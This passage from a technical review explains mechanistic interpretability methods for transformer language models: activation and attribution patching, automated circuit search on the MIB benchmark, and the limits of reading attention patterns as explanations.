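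The pointer task has the same ambiguity. If we swap the pointers, the score moves from position 11 to position 18 under both the eager and the lazy algorithm. Swapping the values distinguishes the two algorithms better. The effect should move from the digit at position 3 to position 11 and then to position 18 under the eager algorithm, but straight from position 3 to position 18 under the lazy one.

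The next step is to patch individual heads and MLPs in the layers where the effect moves. Patching each of the 144 heads at each of 18 positions would take 2,592 runs. Patching each head at all positions together takes only 144, and then only the important heads need to be split by position. After that, the analyst can patch a head's queries, keys, values or attention pattern separately, or patch individual neurons, before moving on to path patching.

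A cut-off makes it harder to read one's expectations into a plot of the results. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

Zhang and Nanda also tested patching several neighbouring MLP layers together, as Meng and colleagues had done to study factual recall in GPT-2 XL. When they corrupted the input with noise and used probability as the metric, joint patches of 3, 5 and 10 layers had peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums of the single-layer effects. Patching one layer at a time gave only a weak peak at layer 15. A strong joint effect may mean that the layers work together, so it isn't evidence that a fact is stored in the middle layer of the window. Zhang and Nanda suggest patching single layers first.

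### Zero, mean, resampled and noisy activations

Noising, also called resample ablation, replaces an activation with its value on another prompt. Ablation can use other replacements, and each removes something different.

| Method | What replaces the activation | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Everything the component writes |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over a dataset | Whatever varies across the dataset |
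| Resample ablation | The component's value on another prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts |

For example, suppose a head writes $c + s$ on the clean prompt and $c - s$ on the corrupted one. The vector $c$ is the same on every prompt in the dataset and might encode that the answer is a digit, while $s$ encodes which digit it is. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the head's mean output is $c$. Let $u$ be the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit difference, and suppose the head affects the answer only by writing along $u$. The changes in logit difference are then

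$$\text{zero: } -(c+s)\cdot u, \qquad \text{mean: } -s\cdot u, \qquad \text{resample: } -2s\cdot u.$$

Resampling has twice the effect of mean ablation because it adds evidence for the wrong digit as well as removing evidence for the right one. Zero ablation also removes $c$, which later components may rely on for reasons unrelated to the choice of digit, and it sets the head's output to a value the head may never produce. Mean ablation avoids part of this problem, although the average can also be a vector the head never produces. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, prefer resampling because it uses only values the component would take on a real input.

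Causal tracing instead creates the corrupted prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the clean one, so this form of denoising needs no second prompt. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that the results depend heavily on the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can sometimes still give the right answer, which leaves nothing for patching to restore.

Zhang and Nanda published the first systematic comparison of noise and token replacement in 2023, when researchers were using both. They set the noise to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. They tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, which the model answered correctly 49% of the time. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in 500 prompts and patched one head at a time.

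The two corruptions led to different lists of heads. With probability as the metric, token replacement detected one of the three name mover heads and three of the four inhibition heads. Noise detected no name movers and two inhibition heads. With noise, head 0.10, which detects repeated names, also had a negative effect, although Wang and colleagues had found it helpful.

In another experiment, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the inhibition heads. This recovered the full logit difference when the prompt had been corrupted by replacing tokens (a score of 1.04), but only about half of it when the prompt had been corrupted with noise (0.49). The result supports their view that noise had disrupted other parts of the mechanism. They call the evidence tentative, and they tested only denoising, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers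 rarely used noise any more by 2024.

### Choosing a metric

The choice of metric can also create or hide an effect.

| Metric | What it measures | A false result it can give |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Preference for the right answer over one chosen wrong answer | Credits a patch that only lowers the wrong answer |
| Log probability | Logarithm of the right answer's probability | Credits a component that raises both answers; misses gains once the right answer is nearly certain |
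| Probability | Probability of the right answer | Hides harmful components when the starting probability is near zero |
| Accuracy or rank | Whether the right answer is on top, or its place in the ranking | Gives all the credit to the component that crosses the threshold |
| KL divergence | Difference between the full output distributions of two runs | Flags changes in words that have nothing to do with the task |

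Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because the components' contributions to it roughly add up. A head that adds 2 to it adds about 2 whatever the other heads contribute, but the head's effect on the probability depends on what the probability was before. Adding 2 to one logit multiplies that token's odds by about 7.4, so a probability of 0.1% rises to 0.7%, while a probability of 25% rises to 71%. Two heads that add the same amount to a logit can therefore have very different effects on the probability.

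The logit difference also cancels out anything that affects both answers equally. A head that raises the logits of all digits by the same amount scores zero. This helps when studying why the model outputs 4 rather than 9, but it would hide the step that makes the model output a digit at all.

Zhang and Nanda ran into the problem with harmful components in GPT-2 small, which has two "negative name mover" heads that reduce its performance on the Mary-and-John task. After token replacement, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The cut-off for detecting a negative effect was about −0.027. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so they missed it using probability, although they detected both heads using the logit difference. When they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected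 neither head using probability.

The metric can also change which position looks important. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers in the factual recall experiments. With token replacement, the total at the last subject token was 4.33 times the total at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference. The evidence that GPT-2 XL recalls facts at the last subject token is therefore weaker when measured by logit difference.

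KL divergence compares the clean output distribution $P_{\text{clean}}$ with the distributions before and after the patch:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{corrupted}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}})$$

This metric penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse. This matters because an analyst who finds half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can appear to have recovered the model's full performance. However, the metric is also sensitive to variation outside the task. Accuracy is too coarse for exploration but suits a final check of whether the circuit gives the right answer.

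Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since this takes little time compared with running the model. They trust the logit difference over the others when the metrics disagree.

### Attribution patching

Every patch needs its own run of the model, so a fine-grained sweep of a large model is expensive. Attribution patching estimates the results from gradients. Let $f(a)$ be the logit difference when the model runs on the corrupted prompt with one activation set to $a$. The exact effect of denoising that activation is $f(a_{\text{clean}}) - f(a_{\text{corrupted}})$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the corrupted value gives

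$$f(a_{\text{clean}}) - f(a_{\text{corrupted}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla f(a_{\text{corrupted}}).$$

Attribution patching runs the model once on each prompt to get the activation differences, then uses one backward pass from the corrupted run to get the gradient for every activation. Nanda estimates that patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, which makes it about 30,000 times faster.

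In a test on GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for most layer outputs, but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP. In general, the approximation works well for small changes in places where the model behaves almost linearly.

A gradient-based estimate can be very inaccurate when an attention weight changes a lot. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, so that the weight on the first is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the difference between their scores. If $s$ goes from −5 in the corrupted run to +5 in the clean run, the weight rises from 0.007 to 0.993. But the curve is almost flat at −5, where the gradient is only 0.0066, so the estimated rise is 10 × 0.0066 = 0.066, about 15 times too small.

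Layer normalisation causes a different error. It rescales the residual stream to a fixed length, so a small change along the stream's own direction doesn't affect the normalised output, and the gradient in that direction is zero. A head's output is usually almost perpendicular to the stream, but patching the whole stream makes a large change along that direction. Nanda expected estimates for the residual stream to be nearly perfect close to the last layer, but layer normalisation made them fail even there.

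The estimate is also computed for each activation with everything else fixed, so it can't detect an AND gate in which both inputs have to change. Exact patching of one component at a time has the same limitation.

Nanda recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses and suggests checking the highest-scoring activations with exact patching. That check catches unimportant components with high scores but misses important ones with scores near zero, such as the attention weight above. Researchers have therefore tried to correct those errors in the estimate itself.

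One correction is AtP*, which Heimersheim and Nanda list among the fast approximations. When a query or key changes, AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only to estimate the effect of the new attention weights. In the example above, this gives the full rise of 0.987. Positive and negative effects along different routes can also cancel, so AtP* repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at different layers.

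Integrated gradients replace the single gradient with the average of the gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean value. With five evenly spaced points, $s$ = −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, the average gradient in the same example is 0.098, so the estimated rise is 0.98, very close to the true rise.

### Automated search for edges

An attention head can matter for several reasons, so a circuit needs edges as well as nodes. ACDC, an automated search that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, patches each edge and keeps those whose effect exceeds a threshold. According to Wu and Barez, this takes two forward passes per edge. They count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so a full sweep needs about 65,000 passes per prompt. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has 386,713 edges.

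Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient estimate to edges. Let $a_i$ be the output of an earlier component $i$ on the clean prompt, $\tilde a_i$ its output on the corrupted prompt, and $h_j$ the input of a later component $j$. With $z$ for the model's output score, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the importance of the edge as

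$$I_{ij} = (a_i - \tilde a_i) \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial h_j}.$$

This version takes the gradient on the clean prompt, so it estimates how much noising the edge would lower $z$. The analyst can then keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges, or start at the logits and add strong edges one at a time, each leading into a component already in the circuit.

EAP-IG adds integrated gradients to edge attribution patching (EAP). One version moves the token embeddings in steps from the corrupted to the clean prompt and averages the gradients at each edge. This takes little compute, but the average may not match the exact effect of patching that edge, even with many steps. A second version interpolates the activations instead, but its compute grows with the number of layers as well as the number of steps.

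Using more steps doesn't make edge scores additive. Patching two edges together can still have a much larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, as the AND and OR gates showed. The highest-scoring edges therefore don't necessarily form the best circuit.

Edin and colleagues address some of these interactions in a method called GIM. One occurs inside the softmax. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with the values 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. Lowering the first score shifts attention to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. In general, if $s_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$, $a_j$ the score that produces it, and $g_j = \partial z / \partial s_j$, then

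$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

The gradient vanishes when all the positions with substantial attention weight contribute equally, even though lowering all their scores together would change the output. GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which spreads the weights over more positions and keeps the gradient from vanishing. When two such positions share the weight, GIM better estimates the effect of patching both scores, but it is less accurate for patching only one, which has no effect.

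Another correction deals with double counting. Suppose a query and a key both depend on the same number $X$, with $Q = 4X$ and $K = 5X$. At $X = 3$ their product is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting $X$ to 0 would lower it by 180. But the gradient at $X = 3$ is 120, which gives a predicted fall of 120 × 3 = 360. GIM divides the gradient by two, which gives the exact answer here because the corrupted value is 0. The gradient at $X = 0$ is 0, so using it would predict no change. GIM also treats the scale factor in layer normalisation as a constant, as Nanda had suggested.

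### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The circuit part of MIB, the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, covers the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, with four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method ranks the edges. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to the whole model, and gives all other edges their values from the corrupted prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

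$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model and $\emptyset$ the model with every component ablated.

Mueller and colleagues summarise the curve of $f$ against circuit size in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it rewards circuits that perform well, even if they outperform the model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. It rewards circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, and a perfect score is 0. CMD is more relevant for studying the model's algorithm, because a circuit can raise its CPR by leaving out components that work against the right answer.

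The table gives the CMD on three combinations of model and task for which exact edge patching was computationally feasible. The last two rows come from a later competition on the same benchmark.

| Method | GPT-2 small, Mary-and-John | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Mary-and-John | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
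| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Resampled scores with optimised selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Exact patching was among the best methods on GPT-2 small but much worse than its own approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they used fewer prompts for exact patching, which is very slow, and because the exact effect of one edge is an imperfect guide to the effect of removing many. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method's scores separated the circuit's edges from the rest. Exact patching scored 0.28 and EAP-IG with activations scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This is good evidence that exact scores for single edges don't guarantee a good circuit, although it comes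 from one model and one task.

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG with interpolated embeddings did best on average across the benchmark, but it didn't always beat plain EAP. On the harder science questions with Llama-3.1 8B, EAP did better, with a CMD of 0.18 compared with 0.22 and 0.37 for the two versions of EAP-IG. Searching with mean ablation gave much worse circuits than searching with resampling. For EAP on GPT-2 small, the CMD was 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.03 with resampling. Part of that gap arises because the benchmark tests circuits with resampled activations.

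The competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, brought modest gains. Nikankin and colleagues recomputed the scores on resampled training prompts and dropped edges whose effect changed sign. They also used optimisation to choose a mix of positive and large-magnitude edges, instead of taking the highest-scoring ones. Their CMD was among the lowest on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 it was 0.45, much worse than EAP's 0.09. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from three attribution methods and a learned edge mask. This hybrid ensemble had the highest CPR on the three combinations in the table (2.43, 1.88 and 1.19). Edin and colleagues have since reported state-of-the-art results for GIM in a comparison that included the ensemble. They used the benchmark's public test set, whereas the competition used a private one, so their figures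 aren't directly comparable with those above.

All these results average over many prompts of the same kind. Wu and Barez found that the methods do worse at explaining a single answer. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, an EAP-IG circuit for the whole Mary-and-John dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while circuits for individual sentences recovered less than 50% on average. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, or 26% of the total, to do better than random selection.

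Wu and Barez improved on this by writing nine paraphrases of each question, building a circuit from each of the ten versions, and keeping the one that best reproduced the model's output on the original question. With 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, these circuits averaged 0.6 on the bounded score. Standard EAP-IG needed 200,000 edges to reach that level. However, choosing the best of ten circuits by the same score that is then reported favours circuits that score well by chance. To check for this, they compared the 500-edge circuits for one randomly chosen Mary-and-John sentence. All of them shared 66 edges, which suggests a common core, but most of each circuit's edges were outside it.

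## What attention patterns show and what they leave out

Patching can show that a head matters without showing what information it reads. The attention pattern gives part of the answer by showing which positions the head attends to. Obtaining the pattern takes one run and no corrupted prompt, so analysts usually look at it as soon as patching has identified a head.

### From an impression to a measurement

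On the pointer prompt "x = 4, y = 9, a = x, b = y, a =", the eager and lazy algorithms require different attention patterns. Both need a head that attends from the final "=" at position 18 to the "x" at position 11. The eager algorithm also needs a head that attends from position 11 to the "4" at position 3, while the lazy one needs a head that attends from position 18 to position 3.

Suppose a plot for this prompt shows a head attending strongly from 18 to 3. It looks like the last step of the lazy algorithm, but the head might attend to the third token of every prompt, or to any digit. To find out, the analyst defines the target by its role in the task and averages the weight over $N$ prompts:

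$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} A^{(p)}_{q(p),\,s(p)}$$

Here $q(p)$ is the position where the step should happen in prompt $p$, and $s(p)$ is the position the head should read. For the last lazy step, $q$ is the final "=" and $s$ is the digit the queried variable leads to. The table gives made-up averages for three kinds of head.

| What the head does | Clean: weight on 4 (correct) | Clean: weight on 9 | Pointers swapped: weight on 4 | Pointers swapped: weight on 9 (correct) |
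|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the pointer | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Attends to the third token | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Attends to any digit | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The clean prompts alone don't separate the first two heads. The third head also looks selective compared with a uniform pattern, which would put 1/18 (about 0.06) on each position. The weight on the wrong digit is therefore a better control than the uniform baseline. Computing the same average for every other head also helps, because a model with 144 heads may contain a few that fit a prediction by chance.

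An average attention weight of 0.5 on the target can mean that the head gives the target about half its attention on every prompt, or all of it on half the prompts and none on the rest. The second pattern would suggest that the model uses two procedures, as in the variable-binding model of Wu and colleagues, so the spread across prompts is worth reporting along with the average.

Another check is to look at the head's attention on prompts the model gets wrong. If the head attends to the wrong digit, the mistake probably arose at or before this step, and the answer seems to follow what the head reads. If the head still attends to the right digit, either something went wrong later or the model doesn't rely on this head. This evidence is still correlational, since an earlier error could change both the pattern and the answer.

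### What the weights omit

The output of a head at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j W_O,$$

and the pattern contains only the weights $A_{ij}$. A head might put 0.9 of its attention on a comma and 0.1 on a digit. If the comma's value vector has length 0.1 after multiplication by $W_O$ and the digit's has length 6, the comma contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the digit one of length 0.6. The digit then dominates the output despite its small weight.

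The pattern also doesn't show what the value vector contains. Under both algorithms, a head at position 18 attends to position 11, so the two patterns can be identical even though the head copies the name x in the lazy case and the digit 4 in the eager one. The token at position 11 is "x" in both cases, so labelling the row with tokens would make a model appear to use the lazy algorithm even if it uses the eager one.

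Finally, later components may not read from the directions the head writes to, so a head can attend to the right position on every prompt and still have no effect on the answer.

Value-weighted patterns address the first of these problems by replacing each attention weight with the length of the vector it contributes, $\lVert A_{ij}\,v_j W_O \rVert$. For a head that writes directly to the output, computing $A_{ij}\,v_j W_O \cdot (u_A - u_B)$ divides the head's contribution to the logit difference among the positions it read. Neither version shows where the information at each position came from. The lengths can also mislead, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them.

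### Attention sinks and changing roles

Since the weights in each row sum to one, a head must put its attention somewhere even when there is no relevant information to move. It often goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes this to the mask that blocks attention to later positions. Every position can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself, so attention never adds information from other tokens to it.

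Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks help a model avoid over-mixing, in which attention blends token representations too much. On this view, a head that attends to the first token is mostly switched off. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews work that treats the sink as an implicit "no-op", and a more recent analysis that finds the sink carries global information that shapes the output. An analyst should therefore check what a head copies from the first token before ignoring that attention.

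In the pointer prompt, an attention sink can look like a step of the algorithm. The first token is "x", the name that position 3 has to receive in step 1 of both algorithms, so a head that uses the first token as a sink will attend from 3 to 1, as step 1 requires. The second statement helps tell them apart, because a head that carries out step 1 attends from 7 to 5, whereas a sink head still attends from 7 to 1. If the model normally receives a start-of-text token, putting one before the prompt also helps, since the sink then usually falls on a token with no role in the task.

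Some analysts drop the attention weight on the first token and rescale the others to sum to 1. If a head puts 0.90 on the first token, 0.08 on the right digit and 0.02 elsewhere, rescaling raises the digit's share to 0.80. This shows how the head distributes the rest of its attention, but it makes a nearly inactive head look strongly focused on the digit. Reporting the original weights as well avoids this problem.

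A head that is inactive on one kind of text may do a definite job on another, so a name like "pointer head" describes only what the head does on the prompts the analyst used. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduced a tool for examining attention heads that follows earlier tools for viewing a unit's activity across the full data distribution. Several heads can also share one step, which makes each head's pattern look weak. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, which are trained to replace a layer and give each feature its own weighted combination of the heads' patterns.

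### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about how to read attention weights before they began tracing circuits in language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, objected to the habit of highlighting the words with the largest weights as the reason for a prediction. Their main models were recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produced a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then passed a weighted average of these states to a classifier.

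Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output, and the change in output when they removed the word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between weights and gradients (1 is perfect agreement) averaged about 0.37 in a recurrent network and about 0.65 in a simpler model that encoded each word separately. They suggested that the recurrent network mixes other words into each hidden state, so a large weight on a state doesn't mean that the corresponding word mattered.

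They then kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely moved the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found nearly maximal differences. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", with the same prediction. Changing the weights did change the output in some cases, such as patient notes that indicated diabetes, where a few words were decisive.

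*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted the correlation results but disputed the experiments with altered weights. A model computes its attention weights using parameters trained with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without a model that would produce them. For a 179-word review, the search for alternative weights also has 179 values to adjust, while the classifier outputs only one number. It's therefore unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same answer, and their existence doesn't make the original explanation false.

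Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests of their own:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On news topics this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the dataset couldn't settle whether attention explains anything. On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the model with eight random seeds to see how much the weights vary anyway. For texts without diabetes they varied a lot, which made the altered weights there less striking.
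- They trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending elsewhere. This worked, but the weights differed less than in the search by Jain and Wallace.
- They gave the weights to a simpler network that saw each word without its context. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the adversarial model.

The last test is good evidence that the original weights carry information about which words matter, although the adversarial weights did just as well on the anemia dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation, but that researchers should hesitate to treat it as the one faithful explanation. Later results were mixed. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes models trained so that their actual weights could mislead an auditor. *Revisiting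 Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training failed to produce different weights on question answering and inference tasks.

For work on single heads, the correlation results matter most. After the first layer of a transformer, each position also contains information from other positions, so an attention pattern shows which positions a head reads but not which words it uses. The results with altered weights matter less here. Suppose positions 3 and 11 both hold a 4 that a head can copy. Moving the head's attention from one to the other wouldn't change the answer, but the head would still be supplying the digit. Such a result does mean that we can't infer from the pattern alone that the answer depends on reading position 3.

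### MechanisticProbe: reading a reasoning tree from attention

In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find multi-step reasoning in attention patterns. They represented the correct solution to each problem as a tree whose nodes are the statements used in the solution, then tried to recover the tree from the model's attention with a method called MechanisticProbe.

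In their simplest task, GPT-2 had to return the $k$-th smallest of 16 numbers, and they fine-tuned a separate model for each $k$ from 1 to 8. The first level of the tree is the $k$ smallest numbers, and the second is the answer among them. They also tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on ProofWriter, which asks whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and on science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC).

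The probe used the last token's attention, averaged over all heads in each layer. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by looking at the most similar known cases, first predicted which statements were useful and then predicted their level in the tree. Hou and colleagues compared its F1 score with the score from a randomly initialised model:

$$S = \frac{F_{\text{model}} - F_{\text{random}}}{1 - F_{\text{random}}}$$

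| Model and task | Task accuracy (%) | Finding useful statements (score × 100) | Finding their level (score × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning, $k$-th smallest | 0 | 6 to 26 | at most 21 |
| GPT-2 after fine-tuning, $k$-th smallest | 91 to 99.6 | 77 to 94 | 88 to 98 |
| LLaMA, ProofWriter, 4 statements | 95 | 45 | 93 |
| LLaMA, ProofWriter, 24 statements | 86 | 9 | 80 |
| LLaMA, ARC, one-step trees | 56 | 97 | 62 |

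(The LLaMA results come from prompts with four worked examples and no fine-tuning.)

Hou and colleagues tested the probe on only the first few layers. In LLaMA, it could identify useful statements by layer 2, but its score for their level rose until the middle layers. In GPT-2, its score for picking out the answer stayed low until layer 10. Hou and colleagues took this as evidence that the models select the relevant statements first and reason over them later.

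To test whether GPT-2 used this information, they removed some of its attention heads. Removing the 10% of heads whose attention was most concentrated on numbers of a particular rank greatly reduced accuracy, while removing the 40% most concentrated on particular positions had little effect. In LLaMA, the score for level had a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy on ProofWriter, and the model was more robust to changes in irrelevant statements on examples where this score was high.

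The removals show that GPT-2 needs heads that are sensitive to rank, but almost any procedure for finding the $k$-th smallest number would need such heads, so this doesn't establish the two-step order. The correlation in LLaMA might partly reflect difficulty, since accuracy and probe scores both tended to fall as the number of irrelevant statements grew. On ARC, the probe identified useful statements almost perfectly, but the model answered only 56% of the questions correctly, so finding the useful statements doesn't ensure that the model uses them correctly. Hou and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't assign a step to any particular head, because it averages over heads.

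### Changing the pattern while the values stay fixed

An analyst can test an attention pattern by patching it, so that the head combines values from the current run with attention weights from another run. The model produces these weights on a real prompt, unlike the weights that Jain and Wallace searched for. Oh and Demberg used this intervention to show that certain heads select a position in the box task.

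In the pointer task, we can run the model on the prompt with swapped pointers, whose answer is 9, and give one head its pattern from the clean run. The two algorithms predict the following:

| Head | Reads in the clean run | Reads with pointers swapped | Answer after patching its pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager, step 2, at position 11 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Eager, step 3, at position 18 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
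| Lazy, step 2, at position 18 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Lazy, step 3, at position 18 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

In each algorithm, one head's attention pattern carries the difference, and the two heads work at different positions. The heads that don't respond still matter, but the difference passes through their values. Patching the query, key and value separately can show this. If the values are swapped instead of the pointers, no pattern in the table changes, so patching patterns would have no effect.

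Freezing instead holds attention patterns at their original weights while the analyst changes something earlier in the model. Suppose we restore the name x at position 18 in the run with swapped pointers. Under the lazy algorithm, the last head should shift its attention from position 7 to position 3, and the answer should become 4. If we freeze that head's pattern, it keeps reading position 7 and the answer stays 9, so the name affects the answer by changing where the head attends.

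Freezing every attention pattern, as in the thought experiment of Elhage and colleagues, makes attention much easier to trace but removes the step that explains why the model attends to one word rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, which map how features in a model affect one another. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". With frozen patterns, the graph connected the first "Sally" directly to the answer but did not show why the model had attended to that word.

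### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath and colleagues filled this gap by splitting up the attention score. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate the residual stream as a sum of a few active features. A feature is a direction that tends to be active on a recognisable kind of input, such as names of aunts and uncles. If the stream is $\sum_m f_m + r_i$ at the reading position and $\sum_n g_n + r_j$ at the source position, where $r$ is whatever the features miss, then the score before scaling is

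$$\Big(\sum_m f_m + r_i\Big)\,M\,\Big(\sum_n g_n + r_j\Big)^{\top}.$$

Multiplying this out gives a term $f_m M g_n^{\top}$ for every pair of features, and the largest terms show which matches raised the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to a connection between two features. The contribution depends on the head's attention weight and on how strongly its value and output matrices turn the first feature into the second, so it includes the content that the attention pattern alone omits. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses a similar expansion to write readable rules describing which combinations of earlier and current features make an output feature more or less likely.

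In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that fetched "Sally" responded to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" feature from the keys of about 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. When they also froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, probably because later heads compensate when their patterns can change.

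An earlier group of heads had moved information about "Aunt" to "Sally", as the previous-token head does in the simple induction circuit. Here, the main match was between a first name and a title that precedes names. Kamath and colleagues set aside the effect of position, so the heads may use position as well as this match.

In another example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. "Concordance" heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and "discordance" heads did so when they clashed. Replacing yellow features with red ones in the queries of these heads shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this intermediate variable. The same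 heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

These interventions are good evidence that the feature matches control the heads' attention. Kamath and colleagues also found that scaling the output of a single such head could flip the answer. This is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because scaling can give one head more influence than it usually has. Their method explains the attention scores rather than the final weights. A position can receive a large weight because the other positions scored badly, and the method doesn't yet find these cases automatically.

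Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account for this competition in a method called ACC++. It extends the work of Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. ACC++ doesn't need trained features. It decomposes the head's own matrix into pairs of directions:

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

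A head's score is high when the reading position has a large component along some $u_k$ and the source position has a large component along the matching $v_k$. ACC++ then works backwards from the answer:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions between which it attends.
2. Split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output along the directions $u_k$ or $v_k$. Each piece is a candidate signal.
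3. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
4. Remove the strongest signals one at a time, recomputing the softmax, until the weight falls below a threshold.
5. Repeat the procedure for the heads that wrote those signals.

This method needs one run of the model and no corrupted prompt. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the resulting graphs had 85 components and 154 edges on average, compared with 205 and 639 for the earlier method. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal from examples in ordinary text. By a statistical test, the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Fitting better than random examples is a weak test, and another language model judged the fit, so the descriptions are only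 suggestive.

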